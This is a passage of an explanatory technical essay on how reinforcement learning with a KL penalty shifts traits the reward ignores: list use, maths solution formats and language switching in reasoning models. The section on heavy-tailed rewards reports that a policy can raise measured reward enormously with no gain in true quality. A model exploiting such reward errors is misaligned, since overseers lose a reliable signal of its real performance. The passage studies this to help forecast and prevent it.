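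An upper limit on the reward does not always prevent an extreme outcome. In the tone example, every excellent answer is assertive, so the share of assertive answers approaches 100% as t grows. The outcome depends on how N is distributed among the highest-scoring answers.

### How rare high rewards reverse the direction

At small t, the direction of the shift depends on the groups' average rewards. At large t, it depends on which group contains more of the top-scoring answers, so the direction can be different.

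In the earlier example of a reversal, where prose always scores 1 and lists score either 0 or 3, the share of lists first falls and then recovers. At t ≈ 0.93, the average weights of the two groups are equal, and the share is back at its original 50%. The no-shift condition holds here only by coincidence, because the two groups have very different rewards. After that, the share of lists keeps rising towards 100%, since only lists ever score 3.

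Shapira and colleagues construct the general case. One group always scores 1, and the other scores R with a small probability η and 0 otherwise. If η·R is less than 1, the second group has the lower average reward, so its share shrinks under a weak tilt. If R is greater than 1, the second group always dominates once the tilt strength t is large enough, because η·exp(t·R) eventually outgrows exp(t) however small η is.

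The reversal can happen under a weak tilt if the rare reward is large. If one list in 20 scores 10 and the rest score 0, lists average only 0.5 but start to gain at t ≈ 0.14. An average from a small sample could easily miss the few high-scoring lists that determine the direction.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The tilted policy exists only if Z is finite, and for some reward distributions Z is infinite at every positive t. These are the *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−a·x).

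Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot control a heavy-tailed reward. If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

Their proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above a very high threshold s to c/s, for some constant c. Each of these answers scores above s, so together they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The divergence is about c/s times the logarithm of how much more common these answers have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than s, so the divergence shrinks to zero as s increases.

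Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, for x above 1. With s = 1,000,000 and c = 10, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 answers, up from once in 10¹⁸. This raises the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence from the old policy of about 0.0003 nats.

Since only one answer in 100,000 has changed, the share of lists can move by at most 0.001 percentage points, however closely lists and reward go together. The reward rises steeply while every yes-or-no trait stays almost as common as before, whereas the bell-curve formula ties the shift in N to the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues worry about the case where the ignored variable is the true quality of an answer, because the measured reward can then become enormous with no gain in quality.

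Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, which is a light-tailed distribution. They then searched for texts with very high scores. A policy that used the best one they found for 1% of its answers would raise divergence by about 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03 points. The search could not cover every possible text, so it does not rule out rare extreme scores. A bounded reward, such as any check that returns 0 or 1, cannot have heavy tails.

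### Best-of-n and filtering

Best-of-n keeps the conditional distribution too, but its weights differ from the tilt's. If we ignore ties, an answer with reward quantile U beats each other draw with probability U, so it beats all n − 1 of them with probability U^(n−1). It could be any of the n draws, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·U^(n−1). Shapira and colleagues derive the shift from this weight:

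E_best-of-n[N] − E_ref[N] = n · Cov_ref(N, U^(n−1))

There is no Z in the formula because these weights already average 1. Unlike the tilt formula, this one describes the actual procedure exactly.

Best-of-n weights an answer by its rank, not by the size of its reward, and the weight never exceeds n. Heavy tails therefore make no difference to best-of-n, and rare high rewards take longer to have an effect. In the example where lists score 0 or 3, best-of-4 reduces the share of lists to 23%, about half the lowest share they reach under the tilt. Lists don't pass 50% again until n = 14.

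Under best-of-n sampling, as under the tilt, an ignored variable can move even when its correlation with the reward is zero. If the model is assertive only in its poor and excellent answers, best-of-2 leaves the share of assertive answers at 66.7%, but best-of-4 raises it to 81.5%.

A simpler method, filtering, keeps every answer whose reward passes a threshold and discards the rest. The kept answers all have equal weight, so the conditional distribution again stays the same. In the list example, keeping only correct answers brings the share of lists to 70% in one step, as an infinitely strong tilt would.

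Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about the average quality of the kept answers as the threshold rises. They write the reward as quality plus an independent error, so quality and reward are positively correlated whenever quality varies. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with that of quality, the average returns to the reference model's average, and the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. The correlation alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Both results assume that error and quality are independent, and they say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

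### Predicting a shift before training

Anyone who can sample from the reference model and compute the reward can estimate these shifts without training anything. For each prompt, we draw many answers, record the reward rᵢ of each and check it for the trait, which gives Nᵢ. The predicted frequency is the weighted average

Σᵢ wᵢ·Nᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(t·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·rⱼ)

Averaging the results over prompts gives the prediction for the whole set. The weights come from each prompt's own answers, so this avoids the mistake of pooling.

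Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this calculation on a large scale. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, whose "gold" scores they treated as the truth. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed reference model, weighted each answer by exp(t·r), where r is a small model's score, and computed the weighted average of the gold scores. The gold score is an ignored variable because the weights depend only on the small model's score.

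The highest average gold score Aouad and colleagues could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for the tilt and for best-of-n applied to the same answers. Replacing the gold score with a yes-or-no check for lists would give a forecast of how often answers contain lists. They did not measure traits of this kind, and they leave tests with policy training to future work. Their results therefore show that the calculation is practical at this scale, but not that it correctly predicts how a trained model behaves.

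The forecast becomes unreliable when a few answers have most of the weight. A common measure is the *effective sample size*, 1/Σᵢwᵢ², which equals the number of answers when all weights are equal and 1 when a single answer has all the weight. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is roughly the number of answers times exp(−t²σ²). With 8,192 answers, this is about 150 at tσ = 2 and about 1 at tσ = 3.

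Rewards of 0 or 1 are much easier to handle. Even at infinite t, the forecast for lists would use all the correct answers, about 3,277 of the 8,192, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

Weighting cannot make up for answers missing from the sample. If the highest-scoring kind of answer appears once in 100,000 draws, a sample of 8,192 misses it 92% of the time. The forecast could then have the wrong sign at large t, and the effective sample size would not show the error.

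### What real training adds

Even a perfect forecast of the tilted policy could be wrong about the trained model. The network may be too limited, or the training too short, to reach that policy. The network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. If lists go with correct answers on mathematics questions, an update that makes lists more common there may also make them more common in replies to unrelated questions, where the formula predicts no change.

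Training also uses a finite sample of answers. If the few correct answers in a batch happen to contain more lists than usual, the update makes lists more likely, and the changed model then produces the later batches. Very rare answers may never appear in training, so their rewards have no effect, however high.

The reward can have errors of its own, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons.

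Finally, the training algorithm can itself be biased, for example towards answers the model already gives often. Experiments with random rewards can reveal such a bias, because a reward unrelated to the answers leaves the tilted policy identical to the reference model.

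## Solution format in maths models trained from scratch

Most published experiments on reward training start from models whose developers haven't disclosed the training text, so outsiders can't tell where a model's habits came from. Zhao and colleagues trained their own models on open datasets, which makes those models' switch from tagged code to Python functions a good first test of the formula.

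The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all were trained on the same two collections of mathematical documents, plus some mixture of three sets of worked solutions.

| Dataset | Solutions | Model that wrote them | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Python function with a fixed name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Code between special tags |
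| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Natural language |

The researchers sometimes repeated a dataset to make its format more familiar, so "8× OpenMathInstruct1" means the model went through that dataset eight times. They then gave each model reward training, mostly with PPO, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made ten passes over the questions. To identify which format the model used, the researchers searched its answers to separate test questions for the fixed function name and the special tags. They counted answers with neither as natural language.

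### Convergence on one format

By the end of the first pass, a 150M model that had been trained on all three datasets was writing almost only TinyGSM functions. Its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. Another model, which had been trained on TinyGSM and 4× OpenMathInstruct1, switched from mostly tagged code to Python functions.

These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model trained on all three datasets still came to favour TinyGSM, but it kept some natural-language answers and reached about the same final accuracy. Removing the penalty gave results much like those at 0.001.

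The 1B models ended up with different formats from the small model. When the training data included both TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, they moved to natural language. With TinyGSM and 4× OpenMathInstruct1, the 1B model moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, although the same data had led the small model to the TinyGSM format.

Zhao and colleagues also saw changes within a single format. They trained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone and tracked the style of its docstrings, the notes at the top of Python functions. At first, the model mixed single and double quotation marks around these notes. During reward training it drifted towards one style, although the choice does not affect what the code computes.

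### The ceiling for TinyGSM

According to the formula, a format's share grows if its answers are correct more often than average, but only up to its share of the reference model's correct answers. We can estimate this ceiling for the 4× run by assuming, for illustration, that the model started with 30% accuracy in the TinyGSM format and 10% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

| Format | Share of all answers | Assumed accuracy | Correct answers in this format |
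|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 28% | 30% | 8.4% of all answers |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% | 10% | 6.2% of all answers |

TinyGSM makes up 31% of the answers in these two formats and 58% of the correct ones. The formula therefore predicts a large shift towards TinyGSM, which is the right direction, but it also predicts that OpenMathInstruct1's share will stay at 42% or more, however strong the tilt.

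A difference in accuracy would not easily close this gap, because TinyGSM would have to be 42 times as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1 for the ceiling to reach 95%.

The formula doesn't explain the effect of the KL coefficient either. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 correspond to tilt strengths of 1,000 and 100, and exp(100) is already about 10⁴³. At both settings, the tilted policy would give practically no wrong answers on any question the reference model can solve, and the mix of formats would be the same for both.

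The way the researchers generated answers may account for some of the convergence. They measured accuracy on one answer per question, which the model wrote by choosing the most likely next piece of text at every step. If the format percentages come from these answers, a format with a 58% chance on every question could appear in every answer. But the model also became slightly less likely to find a correct answer in 64 random attempts, which suggests that it had lost some variety.

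### Why training could pass the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the assumption that training can remove the wrong answers. A small network can't learn to solve every problem so quickly, but it can easily learn to start its answers with a particular line of code.

Suppose each round of training changes only the mix of formats, to match the mix among the previous round's correct answers, while accuracy stays at 30% for TinyGSM and 10% for OpenMathInstruct1. The odds of TinyGSM over OpenMathInstruct1 then triple every round, and TinyGSM's share of the two formats goes from 31% to 58%, 80%, 92% and 97%. An advantage can compound this way under PPO because it keeps drawing new answers from the changed model. A network that can't improve within a format can get more reward only by using the better format more often, so format effectively becomes the rewarded feature.

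The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. If a model gave only correct answers, 58% of them in TinyGSM format, dropping the other 42% would add log(1/0.58), or about 0.55 nats, to the KL divergence. At a coefficient of 0.001, the added penalty equals the reward lost when accuracy falls by 0.055 percentage points. At 0.01, it equals the reward lost when accuracy falls by 0.55 points, which could be enough to preserve a second format that is almost as accurate as the first. That may be why some natural-language answers survived. However, when Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01.

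Zhao and colleagues also tried a method without PPO's constant updating. They drew 64 answers to each training question, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. This is a form of filtering, for which the expected result is the ceiling. They did this three times, each time drawing answers from the latest model but fine-tuning the original one. The models shifted only mildly towards the TinyGSM format and ended up less accurate than with PPO. They suspect that the format changed slowly because each round started from the original model, which fits the idea that PPO passes the ceiling by compounding.

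### Runs that moved towards the less accurate format

Compounding cannot explain a shift toward a less accurate format, and Zhao and colleagues found several such shifts. The clearest was in a 150M model trained on TinyGSM and 8× OpenMathInstruct1. It began with roughly the same mix of formats as the 4× model, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

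| Model and solution data | Winning format | Its initial share | Its initial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | 28%, second | Highest |
| 150M, TinyGSM and 8× OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Highest | Below TinyGSM |
| 1B, all three datasets | Natural language | Lowest | Below TinyGSM |

A 1B model trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 also moved to natural language, although the TinyGSM format was more accurate at the start. The 8× result seems unlikely to be due to chance, because GRPO produced the same winners as PPO in both the 4× and 8× runs.

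One possible cause is that a network can improve faster at some formats than at others. The formula does not account for this because it only reweights answers the reference model can already give. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger models had more capacity to solve problems in natural language. A format that starts out less accurate could then overtake the others during training. The 1B model trained on all three datasets ended up more accurate than its 150M counterpart.

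The 8× run is harder to explain this way, because the model finished with lower accuracy than the 4× model and got worse near the end. It may have improved at OpenMathInstruct1 early on because it was writing more than twice as many answers in that format, and then been unable to switch away from it. But the 4× model had the same imbalance and still switched, so the extra pretraining must have made some difference that doesn't show up in the initial shares and accuracies.

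The average accuracies can also give the wrong prediction, because the tilt works on each question separately, and a strong tilt gives full weight to correct answers even on questions where they are very rare. Suppose a model uses TinyGSM and natural language equally often, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, TinyGSM is right 60% of the time and natural language 40%. On hard questions, TinyGSM is never right and natural language is right 2% of the time. TinyGSM is more accurate overall, at 30% against 21%. Yet under a very strong tilt, its share becomes 60% on easy questions and zero on hard ones, so its average share falls from 50% to 30%.

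In practice, such rare successes may have little influence. A batch of eight answers to one of the hard questions above would contain a correct one only 8% of the time. In Qu (2026), *Primitives and Paths*, small models that could carry out every step of a task separately still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. Counting correct answers by format for each question before reward training would show whether the formula predicts the wrong direction for these runs.

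### Strategies that suit different problems

The importance of comparing answers to the same question is easier to see in an experiment from *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026). The experiment uses invented arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a series of operations and has to find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number.

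Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 2,048 worked solutions. Each solution used a strategy chosen at random, working either forward through the operations or backward from the end. The fine-tuned model also chose between them at random. Both strategies can solve evaluation and inversion problems, but working forward is much easier for evaluation and working backward is much easier for inversion. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on longer problems, using a KL coefficient of 0.05 and rewarding only correct final answers.

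Accuracy rose to at least 95% on both kinds of problem, mainly because the model learned to match the strategy to the problem. When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of answers that used forward solutions ended up at about the same percentage. Seen alone, the rise from half to about 90% in the last case might suggest that training favours forward reasoning in general. In the balanced case, the share hardly moved, even though the model's choice of strategy had changed completely on each kind of problem.

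We can compare these percentages with the ceiling. On the longer problems, models that had learned only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and models that had learned only backward reasoning at about 50%. If each strategy solves nearly all problems that suit it, forward reasoning must also solve about 20% of inversion problems, and backward reasoning almost no evaluation problems. Forward solutions would then make up almost all correct answers to evaluation problems and 17% of correct answers to inversion problems.

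| Evaluation problems in training | Predicted forward share | Observed forward share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | About 50% |
| 75% | 79% | About 75% |
| 90% | 92% | About 90% |

This estimate is rough because it uses other models' accuracies after training. Still, the formula does much better here than on the TinyGSM runs. The unsuitable strategy rarely works on the longer problems, so the ceiling is close to complete convergence and there is little room to exceed it. The models trained on only one strategy also never acquired the other, as the formula predicts for answers that start with zero probability.

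### Internal features that rise with reward

Changes in format can also appear in a model's internal activity, before anyone measures them in its output. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for such changes in the same Qwen model at 13 points during GRPO training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components called features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text.

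Several of the features that grew stronger as reward rose respond to layout. One that responds to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. Two that respond to new lines, section breaks and markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text) each had a correlation of 0.88.

These correlations are much weaker evidence for a correlated shift than they look. They compare averages at different points in training, and anything that rises steadily while reward is rising will correlate strongly with it. The formula uses the covariance between layout and reward, measured before training among answers to the same question.

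The reward also depended partly on format, because an answer earned 1 only if the number was correct and the model put it between answer tags or in a box. The share of answers with this wrapping rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy regardless of wrapping rose only from 27.5% to 31%. Paragraph breaks may therefore have increased along with the wrapping rather than with correct reasoning. When Du and colleagues strengthened a group of the growing features in the original model, 60% of its answers had the required wrapping, which suggests that some of these features help produce it.

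They also found no general shift towards more elaborate layout. Some of the features that weakened in this model respond to heavy markdown.

### Random rewards as a control

The drift towards one style of quotation mark may have occurred because that style happened to be more common among correct answers. It could also have come from a training algorithm biased towards common answers, which would make mixed usage more uniform.

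Random rewards can reveal such a bias. If a coin flip decides each reward, the expected covariance between format and reward is zero, so the formula predicts no change on average. Chance correlations in small batches should push different runs in different directions. If repeated runs all shift towards the same format, something other than covariance with reward must be responsible.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

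Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the rule that limits how much PPO and GRPO can change a model in one update. A common setting lets a word's probability rise by at most 20% of its current value, so a word at 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that clipping therefore strengthens the model's existing habits, and one of Qwen2.5-Math's habits is to reason in the form of code. Accuracy would then rise if its code-style answers are correct more often than its others. This would be a correlated shift in reverse, because the format changes first and correctness follows.

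Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation on the same model. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time, and accuracy often rose when they switched it off, so they concluded that clipping does not cause the gain in accuracy. But they found that the model's answers became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, so clipping could still make a common format more common.

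Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most of the answers are already correct. Their calculation supports only part of this. It shows that random rewards remove, on average, the whole advantage that correct rewards would give correct answers, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. A strong model may train more steadily, but its strength doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

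Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore bring out memorised solutions.

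Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, doubt that memorisation is the main cause. When they gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, its accuracy on puzzles with newly defined operations rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, though they had found no sign that it had memorised them. Its accuracy on BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, fell from 45.2% to 32.7%. They conclude that random rewards help when a model can already solve a task within a few attempts, but this doesn't explain what produces the gains.

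Better answer formatting may explain some of the gain from random rewards. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B only for its answer format raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 14.5 points, nearly as much as the 16.7 points from random rewards. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who did not find consistent gains from random rewards and attribute the earlier results partly to how researchers evaluated the models.

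Gupta and Joshi, who searched for studies up to September 2026, consider the cause still unknown because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Most of this argument is about accuracy rather than format. Researchers would need to count code-style answers across many random-reward runs, with and without clipping, to find out whether the algorithm favours certain formats.

A bias towards common answers could have contributed to the result of the 8× run, where the format that was more common at the start became dominant. In the 4× run, the same bias would have made TinyGSM less likely to overtake a format that was more than twice as common. It would also have made the 1B model less likely to move to natural language, its rarest format. Training the same pretrained models with random rewards would show how large the bias is.

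## Language switching in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers often train them with a verifiable reward that checks only the final answer. Such a reward ignores the language of the working, just as the reward in the word-problem experiments ignored the solution format.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, a model called R1-Zero that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO, starting from a pretrained model. R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final result and for putting its working between the required tags. The check for maths compared the final result with the known answer, and the check for code ran the program on test cases. Neither check depended on the words between the tags. R1-Zero became much better at hard problems, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of working.

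### DeepSeek's ablation

For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the working that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Consistency held steady with the reward but fell gradually during training without it. Maths scores were comparable in both cases, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

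The ablation shows that a correctness reward doesn't keep the language fixed, but it doesn't show why. Mixed answers may have been correct more often, which would make the change a correlated shift. The language may instead have drifted at random. A model that starts close to full consistency has little room to become more consistent, so random drift would also look like a decline.

The KL penalty probably did little to prevent drift in the main training runs. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty therefore no longer pulled the model back towards its original mix of languages.

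### Switching at each stage of training

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models switched between Chinese and English on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. An answer counted as switching if its text, excluding formulas, changed language at least once.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Chinese prompts with switching |
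|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable reward | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable reward | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| R1-Zero | Verifiable reward | 10.9% |
| R1 | Verifiable reward and consistency reward | 27.1% |

On English prompts, none of these models switched more than 0.6% of the time.

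Longer answers have more chances to switch languages, and QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese prompts were about 2.4 times as long as the instruct model's. If a switch were equally likely at every point in the text, the extra length would raise the instruct model's switching rate from 8.8% to about 20%, far below QwQ-32B-Preview's 77.4%. The later QwQ-32B wrote answers about five times as long as the instruct model's, so length alone would raise the rate to 37%, more than the 29.2% that Li and colleagues measured. They caution that these models went through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifiable reward.

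R1-Zero switched languages in fewer answers than R1, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suspect this is because they generated answers by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. But R1-Zero wrote more of its text in a language other than the prompt's, 0.82% against 0.38% for R1, and this share is close to what DeepSeek's reward measured.

### Did switching answers score higher?

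Whether language switching becomes more or less common depends on how it correlates with reward among answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so on net it reinforces switching if the answers that switch tend to earn more reward than the others in their group.

Li and colleagues looked for this pattern at several points during the GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They gave it English problems from MATH500 that it had not trained on.

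| Training step | Answers that switch | Average score, switching | Average score, not switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None |

Answers that switched languages scored higher than those that didn't up to step 800, and switching became more common, as the formula predicts. But small samples weaken this evidence. The figures are all consistent with 128 answers per checkpoint, each scored 0 or 1, so only 32 answers switched at step 0. The gap in scores at that step was 16 points, with a standard error of about 10 even if the answers were independent. The gaps at steps 600 and 800 are clearer. The reversal at step 1,200 may be chance, because only 18 answers did not switch.

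This comparison seems to pool answers across problems, although Li and colleagues describe it as a comparison within groups. At every checkpoint, the differences they report from the "group average" match the differences from the average over all answers to all problems. They found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched more in longer answers, which tended to belong to harder problems. If the small model behaved the same way, pooling would make switching look worse than it was on any one problem, and the true advantage could be larger.

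The size of the change is harder to explain. At step 0, about 14 of the 41 correct answers switched, so tilting that model could raise switching from 25% to only about 34%, at least when we pool the problems, but switching had already reached 66% by step 400. Compounding could explain the larger rise, as it could explain how the TinyGSM format passed its ceiling. If each round of training multiplied the odds of switching by the initial ratio of the two scores, 1.56, switching would reach 66% after four rounds and 99% after 13.

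### Blocking the switches

Li and colleagues also tested whether switching helps a model reason. When QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts, they kept it from writing English by removing English tokens from those it could choose at each step. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0017).

The same restriction improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems, probably because it saw similar ones in Chinese during pretraining, but still switches to English out of habit. They also acknowledge that such a hard restriction may itself lower accuracy, which could explain some of the loss on MATH500.

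These experiments measure the effect of switching in a model already trained with the reward, but the formula uses the correlation before that training, whatever its cause.

### Why the sign can differ

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Logic-RL*, that mixing languages harms reasoning. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on English logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Answers that contained certain words from other languages generally scored lower, yet Chinese words became more common in the model's answers over the first 1,800 training steps.

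If the lower scores reflected a negative covariance within each puzzle, the formula would predict fewer Chinese words. But the puzzles had three to seven islanders, and the starting model solved 40% of those with three and only 2% of those with seven. If the model switched languages more on hard puzzles, answers with switching could score lower overall even if they were more accurate on each puzzle, because pooling can reverse the sign of a correlation, as it did in the earlier example of answer length. Xie and colleagues don't report comparing answers to the same puzzle, so this could explain their result. Drift is also possible, because Chinese words that start out rare can't become much rarer.

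The correlation between language switching and correct answers could also be positive in some models and tasks and negative in others, because switching covers several habits. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview most often switched for a short phrase, such as "undefined", which takes fewer tokens in English than in Chinese. It also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases like "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language entirely when it got stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem. Short phrases could therefore go with correct answers while complete changes of language go with wrong ones, so the overall correlation would depend on which habit is more common.

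To train a classifier to identify helpful switches, Li and colleagues generated answers with and without a switch at a given point. In one set of 2,670 cases, the switch made no difference to correctness in 2,020, corrected a wrong answer in 382 and made a correct answer wrong in 268. Switching helped in only 114 more cases than it hurt, so on a different kind of problem it could easily hurt more often than it helps.

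### Collapse towards English

The shifts are larger when users ask questions in languages the model knows less well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 500,000 English examples and 10,000 in each of five other languages. They then trained the models with GRPO on questions in those five languages, either rewarding only correctness or adding a small bonus for answers in the question's language. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter model on MMATH, a multilingual maths benchmark.

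| Language of question | Steps in that language before GRPO | After correctness reward | After adding the bonus | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 83.1% | 6.5% | 96.5% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| Portuguese | 70.5% | 9.0% | 97.0% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Japanese | 99.0% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 40.3% | 30.9% |
| Korean | 92.5% | 10.1% | 98.2% | 38.8% | 28.1% |
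| Thai | 99.4% | 7.1% | 99.8% | 39.9% | 29.8% |

When only correctness was rewarded, the model went back to reasoning mostly in English. The shift was larger in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the share of reasoning steps in the question's language fell from between 59% and 97% to at most 3%.

The overall percentages are enough to show that a correlated shift cannot account for this collapse. With a reward of 0 or 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(t)/Z, which is never less than 1, so the share of answers that are both correct and in Thai cannot fall. Before GRPO, 25.3% of the larger model's answers to Thai questions were correct and at least 90% Thai. After training on correctness alone, 0.1% were.

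One likely cause of the switching is that the model improved faster in English. Before GRPO, the larger model answered 25.9% of English questions and 25.4% of Thai questions correctly on MMATH, although the gap was wider on a second benchmark (65.9% to 54.7%). The correctness reward raised its MMATH accuracy on English questions to 46.1%. When the bonus kept the model reasoning in Thai, its accuracy on Thai questions rose only to 29.8%.

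Limits on answer length may also favour English. During training, Wang and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the three model families they studied. An answer that is cut off before it reaches the result gets no reward, so training can favour the language that needs fewer tokens even when the reward ignores language.

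Collapse doesn't always happen. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in the language of the question, which they did for about 98% of Greek questions. After further training with a reward for accuracy alone, the figure was 98.2%. A trait that common varies too little for a tilt to have much effect, but the same was true of Thai before it collapsed. The two experiments used different models, fine-tuning data and training settings, any of which could explain the different results.

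### What a consistency reward costs

A consistency reward makes language part of the rewarded feature. Under the formula, this doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and every answer, right or wrong, earns a bonus from 0 to 1 equal to the share of its words in the target language. A wrong answer can then earn at most 1 point, while a correct answer with even a few words in the target language earns more than 1. Under a very strong tilt, the model would therefore still answer correctly whenever the reference model had some chance of producing such an answer, and it would choose the most consistent of the correct answers.

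Accuracy can fall further in real training. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding the bonus lowered average accuracy on MMATH by 6.1 points for the smaller model and 8.2 points for the larger one. Some of this could be noise, since scores varied by as much as 7.7 points when Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times, changing only the random seed. But accuracy fell for both models on both benchmarks, so the bonus likely caused at least some of the drop.

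Much of that loss in accuracy may come from changing the language too abruptly. Wang and colleagues also tried a gradual method, in which they first fine-tuned the models on English solutions with 30% of the lines translated. During GRPO, a correct answer earned the bonus if enough of its steps were in the target language, and the required share rose from 10% to 95%. Over 95% of steps ended up in the target language. Average accuracy on MMATH was 33.0% for the smaller model and 38.3% for the larger one, compared with 32.9% and 40.0% with the correctness reward alone.

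How developers combine the two rewards also matters. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies correctness by a term for the language and script of the reasoning. If that term is zero for English, a correct answer reasoned in English gets no more reward than a wrong one. Accuracy could then fall, even at the exact optimum, on questions that the reference model can solve only in English. After this training, a 30-billion-parameter model reasoned in Cantonese, and its benchmark average was within 1.20 points of an earlier version's. That comparison also includes gains from the rest of the training, so it doesn't show how much the language term alone lowers scores.

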